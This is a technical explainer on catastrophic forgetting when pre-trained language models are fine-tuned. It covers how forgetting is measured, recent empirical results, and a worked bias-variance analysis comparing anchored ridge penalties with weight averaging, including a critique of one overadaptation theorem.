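# Catastrophic forgetting in fine-tuning: bias, variance and regularisation toward the pre-trained weights

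## What forgetting means when a pre-trained model is fine-tuned

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's loss of earlier abilities when it trains on new data. A network computes its outputs using a large number of adjustable values called weights, which training changes in small steps to reduce error on a set of examples. All tasks share the same weights, and ordinary training uses only the current examples, so a step that reduces error on the new data can increase error on earlier tasks.

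Forgetting matters for large language models because developers build them in two stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous and varied collection of text. Fine-tuning then continues training from the pre-trained weights on a far smaller set, such as court opinions, worked maths problems or examples of how an assistant should reply. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, for example, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models on 5 to 100 billion tokens and fine-tuned them on 300,000 to 30 million.

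What the pre-trained model could already do is the upstream task; the new material sets the downstream task. Forgetting is the difference between two errors on the upstream task:

forgetting = upstream error after fine-tuning − upstream error before fine-tuning

The number is negative when fine-tuning improves upstream performance, which is not rare. How large it must be to count as "catastrophic" is a matter of judgement. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, require the later loss to be much greater than the earlier one but don't specify how much, while Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, reserve the word for relative drops of more than 20%. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, define forgetting slightly differently, as any change in the model's outputs on old data. If the outputs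 don't change, the error doesn't either, but outputs can change a good deal without more of them being wrong.

Intransigence is a different failure from forgetting: the model learns the downstream task badly because something keeps it close to its old weights. One line of theory splits a model's total error into a forgetting part and an intransigence part. The two need separate measurements, since a model whose weights never change forgets nothing but also learns nothing. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore record both losses over many fine-tuning settings and compare the best combinations. A model that learns less does not necessarily forget less. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a model of 205 million weights on mathematical text, low-rank adaptation (LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights) learned less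 than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more.

Forgetting is also different from failure on unfamiliar inputs. An image classifier that works by day and fails at night has a robustness problem whether or not anyone fine-tuned it, whereas forgetting is always a comparison between two versions of a model on the same upstream test. The two are easy to confuse because papers on forgetting often label their upstream tests "out of distribution". Rofin and colleagues explain that they mean tasks outside the fine-tuning data, and therefore the base model's general abilities; elsewhere the phrase means altered versions of the training examples. Deliberate unlearning differs from forgetting because it is training meant to remove chosen material from a model, so the rise in error is intended rather than a side effect.

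### From addition facts to language models

The first reports of catastrophic forgetting came from psychology. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on one set of addition facts and then on another, and the network lost the first set. Roger Ratcliff reported the same problem in models of recognition memory a year later, and Robert French reviewed the subject in 1999. As early as 1993, McRae and Hetherington claimed in the title of a paper that catastrophic interference "is eliminated in pretrained networks".

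That was too hopeful. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces reports of forgetting from image classification and reinforcement learning in the 2010s to large language models in the 2020s. Pre-training helps compared with starting from scratch, but the effect of model size is unclear. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compares two earlier findings. Ramasesh and colleagues found that pre-trained networks became more robust as they grew, up to about 100 million weights, while Luo and colleagues found that forgetting got worse with size between 1 and 7 billion weights.

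### Two measures, and how they come apart

Researchers who have the pre-training data usually measure upstream error as pre-training loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token in held-out text. Watts and colleagues report that fine-tuning a conventionally pre-trained model of 60 million weights on computer code raised this loss by about 0.5. With natural logarithms, this means the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 40%. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer and colleagues (2025) prefer perplexity, the exponential of this loss, to accuracy for small models because perplexity is smoother and less noisy.

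The other measure is accuracy on general benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Few companies publish their pre-training data, so this is often the only choice. Benchmark accuracy is also closer to what users care about. Marek and colleagues use pre-training loss for the models they train themselves and three science and general-knowledge benchmarks for a public chat model.

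Loss and benchmark scores can disagree. A model that has learned to reply like an assistant may well predict raw web pages worse but answer questions better. Loss averages over all kinds of text, so it barely changes when a rare skill is severely damaged, and benchmarks miss damage to skills they don't test. For example, Thede and colleagues report that an 80-billion-weight Qwen model, after further training on legal data, scored 0.4% higher on a standard knowledge test and 0.7% higher on instruction following, while its multilingual scores fell by 16.4%.

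The average also depends on which benchmarks are included. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) uses five commonsense benchmarks to test a model fine-tuned on maths, and leaves out two others because scores on them rose. This is defensible if the aim is to study only drops in score, but under the signed definition above, gains count too, so leaving them out makes forgetting look larger.

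Gains and losses can also cancel within a single benchmark. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned Qwen model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems fell from 46.2% to 39.7%, a net loss of 6.5 points. The model went from right to wrong on 9.1% of the problems, so it must have gone from wrong to right on about 2.6%. The change in average accuracy hides these gains and an equal share of the losses. The paper cites the 9.1% figure as support for the view that lost knowledge caused the drop, but it isn't evidence of this, because the gross loss can never be smaller than the net loss, whatever the cause.

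Harmon and colleagues base their whole method on such counts. They call an item forgotten if the model answered it correctly before training and wrongly after, and they call the opposite change backward transfer. Lucky guesses inflate both counts on multiple-choice tests, so their method subtracts the number of changes expected from chance. If a model with accuracy a either knows an answer or picks evenly among k options, it gets a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the items right by luck. The forgetting rate expected from chance is this share before training multiplied by the error rate after training. For a four-option test on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, that is 0.2/3 × 0.3, or 2%. A raw forgetting rate of 10% then becomes 8% (the paper prints "about 6%", which does not follow from its own formula). Real models do not guess evenly, but the corrected rate tracks a stricter one that they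 compute using only items where repeated runs agree.

How much a model appears to have forgotten depends partly on the format of the question. Harmon and colleagues found that models specialised for code seemed to forget a great deal when prompted like a chat assistant, partly because they placed correct answers inside programs. Much of the apparent loss disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples.

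A model may therefore fail a test and still hold the knowledge. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. Zheng and colleagues then briefly retrained the model on half of the old data, and accuracy recovered on the other half. Retraining on one half could hardly restore facts that appear only in the other, so they concluded that the facts had survived. Palit and colleagues observed a recovery without any old data. Recall of one group of invented biographies collapsed, partly returned while training continued on new biographies alone, and later declined slowly. The definition used here still counts the collapse as forgetting, because it covers only performance at the time of testing, not whether the knowledge was erased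 or became inaccessible.

### How large the effect is now

Harmon and colleagues compared almost thirty pairs of models before and after common kinds of further training. The table gives some of their overall results as percentages of test items, corrected for chance. The ceiling is the percentage that the earlier model got right without guessing, which is the most it could lose.

| Model after training | Kind of training | Forgotten | Ceiling | Gained |
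|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 7B | continued pre-training on code | 7.6 | 60.4 | 6.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct, 7B | instruction tuning | 8.2 | 58.6 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8B | instruction tuning | 10.8 | 54.5 | 11.4 |
| QwQ, 32B | reasoning | 5.4 | 72.3 | 10.3 |
| LIMO v1, 32B | reasoning, small dataset | 2.6 | 74.3 | 6.2 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning, 7B | reasoning, code only | 17.7 | 62.4 | 6.7 |
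| OpenMath2, 8B | maths only | 28.8 | 54.5 | 4.2 |

Most of these models come from large, mixed training programmes, and they lose a modest share of what they could do while gaining about as much or more elsewhere. By contrast, OpenMath2, which was trained narrowly, lost more than half of the answers it had previously got right. Broad averages also hide weak spots. After instruction tuning, the Llama model lost 25.3% of items in a category built from sports and film questions.

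These models date from 2024 and 2025. Thede and colleagues still found forgetting when they tested seven models with 4 to 80 billion weights, some from the same Llama 3.1 generation and some from Qwen 3, the successor to Qwen 2.5. In their controlled comparison, training on example answers produced an average relative decline of 12.7%, compared with less than 3% for a method that trains on preferences between pairs of answers. Their figures are not directly comparable with those in the table because they include changes such as shorter replies, which a user might not regard as errors.

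### Bias, variance and one weight measured four times

Upstream error can rise because the downstream task needs different weights, or because the fine-tuning examples are so few and noisy that the weights move partly at random. The tools for separating these causes come from ordinary regression. Most theories of forgetting replace the network with a linear regression, whose prediction is a weighted sum of its inputs.

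In a simple example, a quantity y depends on an input x through a single weight w, y = wx + noise. The true w is 1, and the noise has mean 0 and variance 4. Someone who does not know w takes four measurements, all at x = 1. The least-squares estimate of w, which minimises the sum of squared errors on the data, is the average of the four y values.

Now imagine repeating the exercise many times with fresh noise. Each repetition gives a different estimate ŵ; let m be their long-run mean. Writing ŵ − w as (ŵ − m) + (m − w) and squaring gives

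average of (ŵ − w)² = (m − w)² + average of (ŵ − m)²

because the cross term contains ŵ − m, which averages to zero. The first piece on the right is the squared bias, the error that remains however often one repeats the exercise. The second is the variance, the scatter from one dataset to the next. For the plain average the bias is 0 and the variance is 4/4 = 1, so the expected squared error is 1. (Predicting a new measurement adds another 4 for its own noise, which no estimate can remove.)

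Ridge regression accepts some bias to reduce the variance. It minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty λw², where λ sets the strength, and in this example the solution is

ŵ = (y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄) / (4 + λ)

Its squared bias is λ²/(4 + λ)² and its variance is 16/(4 + λ)².

| λ | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
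| 12 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.63 |

The best setting is λ = 4, the noise variance divided by w², and it halves the error. So even on the task it was fitted to, the estimate that fits the data most closely can be improved by shrinking it partway toward zero. Overadaptation is the same effect in fine-tuning, where moving the weights partway back toward their pre-trained values improves performance on both the old and new tasks. Ridge regression shrinks toward zero, but replacing λw² with λ(w − w₀)² makes it shrink toward any starting weight w₀.

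### More weights than data

Fine-tuning usually involves more weights than data points, unlike the example of four measurements of one weight. Even the smallest model of Bethune and colleagues has 41 million weights, while their largest fine-tuning set has 30 million tokens. Rofin and colleagues also assume fewer data points than weights in their simplified model of fine-tuning. Many settings of the weights then fit the data perfectly, including its noise, and the result depends on which of them training reaches.

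To see this in the example, we attach to each of the four measurements a list of p further inputs that have nothing to do with y. The squares in each list add up to 4, so every entry is tiny when p is large. The four lists are at right angles to one another, as long random lists nearly are. There are now p + 1 weights and four equations. The minimum-norm solution is the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. It matters because gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure behind most training, arrives at this solution in linear regression if it starts from zero. Each step is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights never move in a direction at right angles to all of them. If gradient descent starts from pre-trained weights instead, it arrives at the perfect fit nearest to them.

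If a solution puts weight ŵ on the real input, its weights on the irrelevant inputs must produce the residuals y₁ − ŵ, y₂ − ŵ and so on. The smallest weights that produce each residual add a quarter of its square to the sum of squared weights. The minimum-norm solution therefore minimises ŵ² plus a quarter of the summed squared residuals. Multiplying this by 4 gives the ridge problem with λ = 4. The minimum-norm model therefore puts the same shrunken weight on the real input as the best ridge estimate, even though it has no explicit penalty and fits all the noise.

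The irrelevant weights now contain the noise, and the harm it does depends on p. A new measurement comes with a new random list, which barely overlaps with the four old ones when p is large, and the extra squared error averages 14/p. With p = 4, the total expected error is 0.5 + 3.5 = 4, four times the error from averaging the measurements. With p = 1,000, it is 0.514, about half the error from averaging. Both models fit their training data perfectly, but the second is a case of benign overfitting, in which a strong input carries the signal while many weak ones absorb the noise and hardly affect new predictions.

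Overfitting is often more harmful in real fine-tuning. When Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned models on small datasets, training loss went to zero as the models memorised the data, while loss on held-out downstream text fell at first and then rose. They kept the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss.

When overfitting is benign, it is benign only for inputs like those of the downstream task. The squares of the irrelevant weights in the example add up to 3.5 on average, whatever p is. When p is large, these weights add almost nothing to the downstream error, because each irrelevant input is tiny. Suppose that on the upstream task the same inputs vary independently, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that their correct weights are zero. The absorbed noise then adds 3.5 to the upstream squared error, regardless of p.

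## Bias and variance on the upstream task, worked out for a single weight

A model with a single weight is enough to show how noise absorbed during fine-tuning and a real difference between the two tasks both add to the upstream error, and how each contribution changes if the weight moves only part of the way to its fine-tuned value.

Let w₀ be the pre-trained weight, and suppose that it is exactly right for the upstream task. The right downstream weight is w₀ + d. The difference d varies from one downstream task to another, with mean 0 and mean square ζ (zeta), the task difference. The fine-tuning data do not reveal d itself. They give an estimate d + e, where the error e comes from noise in the data, is unrelated to d, and has mean 0 and variance v. Fine-tuning moves the weight a fraction p of the estimated way (p no longer stands for a number of inputs), so that it ends at

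w = w₀ + p(d + e)

Full fine-tuning is p = 1, and p = 0 leaves the model as it was. If the inputs of both tasks have a mean square of 1, the expected squared error of the predictions is the squared distance between w and the right weight, apart from noise that no weight could predict. On the upstream task that distance is p(d + e). Squaring and averaging removes the cross term, because d and e are unrelated, and leaves

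upstream error = p²ζ + p²v

The upstream error was zero before fine-tuning, so this error is also the amount of forgetting. The term p²ζ is the upstream bias, which would remain even if the fine-tuning data had no noise, because the downstream task needs a different weight. The term p²v is the upstream variance. Averaging the weights from four independent fine-tuning runs, each on fresh data, would cut it to a quarter, and averaging more runs would bring it closer to zero.

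On the downstream task, the weight misses its target by pe − (1 − p)d, which gives

downstream error = (1 − p)²ζ + p²v

The variance term is the same as before, but the bias now shrinks as p grows. The table shows this for ζ = 1 and v = 0.5.

| p | Upstream bias | Downstream bias | Variance (either task) | Upstream error | Downstream error | Sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
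| 1/3 | 0.111 | 0.444 | 0.056 | 0.167 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 2/3 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

Reducing p from 1 to 2/3 lowers both the upstream and downstream errors, so the fully fine-tuned model is overadapted. Reducing p further, to 1/3, lowers the upstream error again but raises the downstream error to 0.5. This downstream error is still no worse than with full fine-tuning, and the model forgets only a ninth as much.

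Setting the derivative of the downstream error to zero gives the best fraction for the downstream task:

p* = ζ/(ζ + v)

p* is below 1 whenever the data contain any noise, so in this model full fine-tuning on noisy data always overadapts, though perhaps only slightly. With v = 0.05, p* is 0.95, and stopping there lowers the downstream error only from 0.050 to 0.048 but reduces forgetting by 9%. With v = 2, p* is 1/3, and full fine-tuning leaves a downstream error of 2, twice that of the pre-trained model.

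The same ratio determines how much of the forgetting is due to noise. For every p, variance makes up a share v/(ζ + v) of the upstream error, and this share equals 1 − p*. In the table, variance accounts for a third of the forgetting, and the best downstream step is a third shorter than the full one. Someone who fine-tuned a one-weight model on many fresh datasets could measure the variance share and use it to predict how far to move the weight back toward its pre-trained value.

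On the upstream task, there is no trade-off between bias and variance. Both upstream terms contain the factor p², so a shorter step reduces both, and the upstream error is lowest with no step. The trade-off is in the downstream error, where a shorter step reduces variance but increases bias, and therefore also in the sum of the two errors. *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Hao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), whose theorem about linear regression rests on the same split between task difference and noise, describes regularisation as reducing forgetting by balancing bias and variance. This description fits the sum of errors, which the theorem covers, but not the upstream error alone, because both upstream terms in the paper's formula for a weight average are proportional to the square of the averaging weight.

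### Where a penalty and an average differ

An anchored penalty, which is the ridge penalty in its λ(w − w₀)² form, and weight averaging are two ways of making p smaller than 1. If S is the sum of the squared inputs in the fine-tuning data, the solution with the penalty is

w = w₀ + S/(S + λ) × (d + e)

so that p = S/(S + λ). Weight averaging takes (1 − τ) times the pre-trained weight plus τ times the fully fine-tuned one, so that p = τ. With one weight, then, the two methods produce exactly the same models. Every λ has a matching τ, and using both together gives nothing that one of them could not give alone.

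The noise in the estimate is v = σ²/S, where σ² is the noise variance of a single measurement. Substituting this into the formula for p* gives the best penalty for the downstream task, λ = σ²/ζ. With four measurements at x = 1 and noise variance 2, v is 0.5, and p is 2/3 at λ = 2 and 1/3 at λ = 8, as in the table. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, recommend the anchored penalty as a standard baseline for image networks. They trace the idea of shrinking toward a chosen target back to Stein's work in statistics, and they interpret the penalty as a prior, a belief, held before seeing the data, about where the right weights lie.

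With several weights, the penalty and averaging no longer have the same effect. Let Sᵢ be the sum of squared inputs along axis i, where the axes in weight space are chosen so that the fine-tuning inputs are uncorrelated along them. The penalty moves the weights by a fraction Sᵢ/(Sᵢ + λ) that differs between axes, whereas averaging uses the same fraction τ for all of them. Because vᵢ = σ²/Sᵢ, the axes with the least data are the noisiest, and the penalty moves the weights by the smallest fraction along those axes.

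If ζ is the same in every direction, a single λ = σ²/ζ gives each direction its own best fraction, ζ/(ζ + vᵢ). Dar, LeJeune and Baraniuk (2021) derived this in *The Common Intuition to Transfer Learning Can Win or Lose* for linear regression with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. Their formula for the downstream error is the one-weight expression above, summed over directions.

A case with two directions, one strong and one weak, shows the difference. There are eight fine-tuning examples with noise variance 2, and ζ = 1 in both directions. On the downstream task, the strong input has mean square 1, which gives S = 8, v = 0.25 and a best fraction of 0.8. The weak input has mean square 1/16, which gives S = 0.5, v = 4 and a best fraction of 0.2. On the upstream task both inputs have mean square 1, so an error in the weak direction does sixteen times as much harm there as downstream.

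| Model | Fraction moved, strong direction | Fraction moved, weak direction | Upstream error | Downstream error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.06 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 1 | 1 | 6.25 | 0.50 |
| Average, τ best for downstream | 0.68 | 0.68 | 2.89 | 0.34 |
| Penalty, λ best for downstream | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Both methods undo overadaptation, but the average keeps 68% of a very noisy step in the weak direction. As a result, it forgets almost three times as much as the penalty and does worse on the downstream task. The penalty's advantage depends on the assumption that ζ is equal in all directions. If the tasks differed mainly along the weak direction, the penalty would hold the weights back where they most needed to move, and the average could do better.

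The methods also differ on real networks. *RoFt-Mol* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compared them on networks that predict the properties of molecules. For networks pre-trained without labels, averaging did well at classification but poorly at predicting numerical values. The anchored penalty did better at predicting numerical values but needed more tuning. These results cover only downstream performance, and they do not show that weak, noisy directions are the reason for the differences.

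### The midpoint

In the one-weight table, the sum of errors is smallest at p = 1/3, half of the downstream-best 2/3. This is no accident of the numbers. Completing the square turns the downstream error into

downstream error = (ζ + v)(p − p*)² + ζv/(ζ + v)

while the upstream error is (ζ + v)p². These are two parabolas of the same width, one with its lowest point at p* and the other at 0, and their sum is lowest halfway between.

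The argument carries over to many weights. Let θ₀ be the pre-trained weights, still exactly right upstream, and let θᵣ be the anchored ridge solution with the downstream-best λ = σ²/ζ. The feature covariances H₁ (upstream) and H₂ (downstream) measure how much each direction matters to each task. For any weights θ,

upstream error = (θ − θ₀)ᵀ H₁ (θ − θ₀)

For the downstream error, suppose that the noise is Gaussian and that the gaps between the right upstream and downstream weights are independent Gaussian numbers with variance ζ. Then θᵣ is the mean of the right downstream weights given the fine-tuning data. Whatever uncertainty remains about those weights averages to zero around θᵣ, so the cross term vanishes, just as it did in the original split into bias and variance:

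downstream error = (θ − θᵣ)ᵀ H₂ (θ − θᵣ) + a constant

Setting the gradient of the sum to zero gives

θ = (H₁ + H₂)⁻¹ (H₁θ₀ + H₂θᵣ)

If the two covariances are equal, they cancel, and the best model is the midpoint of θ₀ and θᵣ. No other model computed from the same fine-tuning data has a lower expected sum of errors, whatever λ or mixture of penalty and averaging it uses. Without the Gaussian assumption, the midpoint is still the best among all methods whose weights depend linearly on the fine-tuning labels.

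This result is derived from the model's assumptions and is not a published theorem, though closely related results have been published. Hao and colleagues show in an appendix that, for a given λ, the averaging weight that minimises the sum of the upstream and downstream errors is half the one that minimises the downstream error. At the λ that is best for the downstream task, averaging cannot reduce the downstream error further, so their result also gives the midpoint of θ₀ and θᵣ. However, it compares only averaging weights and does not show whether another method would do better. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) analyses two linear tasks without noise, again with pre-trained weights that are exactly right. In that setting θᵣ equals the fully fine-tuned weights, and if all inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the midpoint has half the total error of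 either θ₀ or θᵣ.

The covariance-weighted formula is also used in model merging, which combines separately trained models into one. *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) derives it for two linear models from the requirement that a single model's outputs stay close to those of each original on that original's training data. The formula reduces to simple averaging when the covariances are the same, and *ACE-Merging* (2026) builds a newer method on it. In merging, both endpoints are the trained models themselves, but here the downstream endpoint is θᵣ, which the penalty has already pulled toward θ₀. This difference matters when the data are noisy. In the one-weight example, the midpoint between the pre-trained and the fully fine-tuned weight has a total error of 0.75, compared with 0.667 for the midpoint between the pre-trained weight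 and the ridge solution.

That gap is modest because parabolas are flat near their lowest point. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) reports a similar result from averaging image classifiers' weights from before fine-tuning with those from after. On ImageNet and five altered versions of it, the best mixing coefficient beat a fixed 1/2 by at most 0.4 percentage points on average. Those tests measured robustness on the downstream task rather than forgetting, so they don't check the midpoint result.

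When the covariances differ, the best compromise lies closer to θ₀ in directions that matter more upstream. In the two-direction example, it moves half of the ridge step along the strong direction but only 1/17 of it along the weak one. The total error is 0.66, compared with 0.70 for the plain midpoint and 1.25 for the ridge solution. Using the formula requires an estimate of H₁, which Fisher weighting is meant to provide.

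Adding the two errors with equal weight is also a choice. Someone who cares c times as much about the upstream task can replace H₁ by cH₁. With equal covariances, the best model then lies 1/(1 + c) of the way from θ₀ to θᵣ, or a quarter of the way if c is 3.

### If the pre-trained weights are not exactly right

All these results assume that the pre-trained weights are the best possible upstream estimate, which the fine-tuning data could not improve. *VeFA* (2025), which also measures forgetting as the rise in expected pre-training loss, uses a similar assumption to conclude that the rise cannot be negative. But upstream performance sometimes improves after fine-tuning, so the assumption cannot always hold.

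The one-weight model can accommodate this. Suppose the pre-trained weight misses the right upstream value by a random amount with mean 0 and mean square s, unrelated to the task difference and to the fine-tuning noise. Let ζ now be the mean squared gap between the two right weights. Fine-tuning gradually replaces the old error with a new one:

upstream error = (1 − p)²s + p²(ζ + v)

The upstream error before fine-tuning was s, so full fine-tuning reduces it whenever s is larger than ζ + v. This can happen if the pre-trained model is poor, the tasks are close and the new data are plentiful. Even when s is small, a short enough step helps a little. With s = 0.1 and the earlier values ζ = 1 and v = 0.5, the upstream error is lowest at p = 0.0625, but it falls only from 0.1 to 0.094.

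The best penalty for the downstream task is also weaker when the starting point is imperfect, because the mean squared distance from the pre-trained weight to the right downstream weight is now ζ + s. The downstream-best λ therefore falls to σ²/(ζ + s). Dar and colleagues likewise divide the noise variance by the sum of the task difference and the source model's estimation error, for the case where that model had more data than weights. In the example, the downstream-best fraction rises from 0.667 to 0.6875. The sum of errors is now smallest at 0.375, which is halfway between the best points for the two tasks and slightly further from the pre-trained weight than under the original midpoint rule.

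## Overadaptation in a linear model and in language models

Three language models fine-tuned to follow instructions did so better once their weights were averaged with the original ones. To explain this overadaptation, Hao and colleagues, who ran the experiment, analysed a pair of linear regressions with more weights than examples. The regressions extend the central idea of the one-weight model to many directions in which the weights can move, with too few examples to determine them all.

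### Two tasks and four sets of weights

The true weights are θ_c + α₁ for the upstream task and θ_c + α₂ for the downstream task, where θ_c is shared. α₁ and α₂ are random and independent, with mean squares ζ₁ and ζ₂ per weight, so the task difference is ζ₁ + ζ₂. The theorem assumes that ζ₁ is much smaller than ζ₂, so the task difference is nearly ζ₂, written as ζ from here on. Each task has n examples. The rows of the matrix X₁ are the upstream inputs, and y₁ contains their labels. X₂ and y₂ are the inputs and labels for the fine-tuning data.

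Hao and colleagues compare four estimators. The pre-trained weights are the minimum-norm fit to the upstream data:

θ₀ = X₁ᵀ(X₁X₁ᵀ)⁻¹y₁

Unpenalised fine-tuning moves from θ₀ to the nearest weights that fit the new data perfectly, noise included:

θ(0) = θ₀ + X₂ᵀ(X₂X₂ᵀ)⁻¹(y₂ − X₂θ₀)

The last bracket contains the pre-trained model's errors on the fine-tuning examples. Anchored ridge regression corrects these errors only in part:

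θ(λ) = θ₀ + X₂ᵀ(X₂X₂ᵀ + nλI)⁻¹(y₂ − X₂θ₀)

The averaged weights are (1 − τ)θ₀ + τθ(λ), where λ may be zero.

The paper prints the ridge formula without the leading θ₀. With a very strong penalty, that version would send every weight to zero instead of back to its pre-trained value. The paper's objective also mistakenly multiplies both the squared errors and the penalty by 1/n, which would put λ in the solution where the paper has nλ. The formula above minimises (1/n)‖X₂θ − y₂‖² + λ‖θ − θ₀‖². The appendix uses this corrected form in its proofs, so the errors do not affect the theorem. Here λ is a penalty per example, and nλ corresponds to λ in the one-weight model.

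Unpenalised regression represents training until the model has fitted all its data, and ridge regression represents stopping early. Hao and colleagues connect these regressions to real networks using the idea that a network behaves almost linearly when its weights change very little.

### The assumptions

In the theorem, the feature covariances have the same axes on both tasks and take only three values.

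| Directions in weight space | Importance upstream (H₁) | Importance downstream (H₂) |
|---|---|---|
| The first k | 1 | 1 |
| From k + 1 to q | γ | γ |
| From q + 1 to M, the total number of weights | γ | 0 |

A few directions matter a great deal, and a very large number matter slightly. Hao and colleagues cite measurements of curvature in trained networks that show roughly this pattern. The zeros represent what they call the sparsity of the downstream task. Fine-tuning covers a narrow subject, so its inputs do not vary along most of the directions that pre-training used.

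The remaining conditions set how these quantities scale as n grows. The number of strong directions k stays fixed. M grows faster than n, which makes overfitting benign during pre-training. The number of active downstream directions q is larger than n but grows only in proportion to it, so there are too few weak directions to absorb the fine-tuning noise harmlessly. The noise variance σ² of the fine-tuning labels and the task difference ζ are of the same order. Both shrink as n grows, but slowly enough to outweigh the errors left over from pre-training.

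In this set-up, fine-tuning leaves the weights unchanged along the directions marked zero, because the data contain nothing there, so it causes no forgetting along them. Each direction in which the weights do move matters exactly as much to the old task as to the new one. The theorem therefore does not cover the case where absorbed noise hardly affects the new task but ruins the old one.

A last condition requires qγζ to exceed 2c₁σ², where c₁ is a constant from the proof. Here qγζ is roughly the pre-trained model's downstream error in the weak directions, and the condition ensures that fine-tuning beats no fine-tuning on the new task. Going by the appendix's list of constants, c₁ is at least 26 million, so qγζ would have to be more than 50 million times the noise variance σ². Proofs of this kind use generous bounds, and the inequalities very probably hold far more widely. But when noise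 is as low as the condition requires, the best step would usually differ from the full step by a millionth or less. The theorem establishes which model has the lower error but does not guarantee that the difference is large enough to notice.

### The four error terms

The main lemma approximates the errors of all four estimators. It uses the matrix

P = X₂ᵀ(X₂X₂ᵀ + nλI)⁻¹X₂

which generalises the fraction moved in the one-weight model. Along an axis where the squared fine-tuning inputs add up to S, the fraction is S/(S + nλ). Along an axis that the data do not reach, it is zero. Writing tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, the lemma gives

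downstream error ≈ ζ tr[(I − τP)²H₂] + τ²σ²V

upstream error ≈ τ²ζ tr[P²H₁] + τ²σ²V

where V = tr[(X₂X₂ᵀ + nλI)⁻²X₂H₂X₂ᵀ]. Setting τ = 1 gives the ridge model, τ = 1 with λ = 0 gives unpenalised fine-tuning, and τ = 0 gives the pre-trained model.

The term ζ tr[(I − τP)²H₂] is the downstream bias, the part of the task difference that fine-tuning has not yet corrected. Full fine-tuning reduced it to zero in the one-weight model but cannot do so here, because n examples determine at most n of the q active directions. Roughly ζγ(q − n) remains no matter how long training continues.

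The downstream variance is τ²σ²V. For Gaussian inputs and no penalty, V is close to n/(q − n). If q is twice n, the noise variance in the fine-tuned model's predictions is about the same as that of a single label. If q is 10% larger than n, it is about ten times as large. When q is far larger than n, the noise spreads over so many weak directions that the variance is close to zero, and overfitting is benign again.

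On the upstream task, the bias is τ²ζ tr[P²H₁], which grows with the distance the weights have moved toward the new task. The variance is τ²σ²V, the same as downstream, because H₁ and H₂ are equal in every direction the weights move.

The lemma drops the terms that come from the shared part θ_c, from ζ₁ and from noise in the pre-training data, but the ζ₁ term is not always negligible. The pre-trained model has an upstream error of about ζ₁Mγ, because its n examples leave most of the M directions undetermined. Under the stated conditions, both this error and ζ shrink as n grows, but the error does not necessarily shrink faster. Also requiring ζ₁Mγ to be much smaller than ζ would fix this.

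### The threshold λ′

Differentiating the downstream error of the ridge model with respect to λ gives 2n(nλζ − σ²) times a positive quantity. The error therefore falls until λ reaches

λ′ = σ²/(nζ)

and rises afterwards. The total penalty at this point, nλ′, is σ²/ζ, the same value as in the one-weight model. It can be read as a number of measurements. If the noise variance is 2 and ζ is 1, the pre-trained value of a weight deserves as much trust as two new measurements of that weight at x = 1. Noisier data call for a stronger penalty and a larger task difference calls for a weaker one. With twice as many examples, the best penalty per example halves. The covariances do not enter the formula at all.

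The theorem has three parts. In each, the inequalities hold with high probability over the random inputs.

- For any λ above 0 and up to 2λ′, the ridge model has a lower downstream error than unpenalised fine-tuning, which in turn has a lower one than the pre-trained model.
- For the same range of λ, averaging the ridge model with the pre-trained one lowers the sum of upstream and downstream error, provided that τ is at least half of τ′(λ), the value that is best for the downstream task.
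- For λ below λ′, averaging with τ between τ′(λ) and 1 lowers the downstream error itself.

The first part holds for penalties up to 2λ′ because the error falls more steeply before λ′ than it rises after it, so even a penalty twice as strong as the best one gives a lower error than no penalty.

The paper's expression for τ′ simplifies to

τ′(λ) = ζ tr[PH₂] / (ζ tr[PH₂] + (σ² − nλζ)V)

With λ = 0, this is the many-weight version of ζ/(ζ + v). As λ increases, the penalty removes more of the excess step, leaving less for averaging to undo. At λ′, the bracket σ² − nλζ is zero and τ′ equals 1, so any averaging makes the downstream task worse. Above λ′, τ′ is larger than 1. The penalty then keeps the weights too close to θ₀, so the best model lies beyond the ridge solution, on the side away from θ₀.

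### Is averaging better than a penalty?

For the downstream task alone, the theorem does not support the claim in Hao and colleagues' abstract that averaging is "a more effective solution" than regularisation. Averaging beats the ridge model only when λ is below λ′, that is, when the penalty was too weak. Someone who has found λ′ gains nothing on the new task by averaging afterwards. The practical case for averaging is that trying many values of τ on a finished model takes little compute, whereas each new λ requires another training run.

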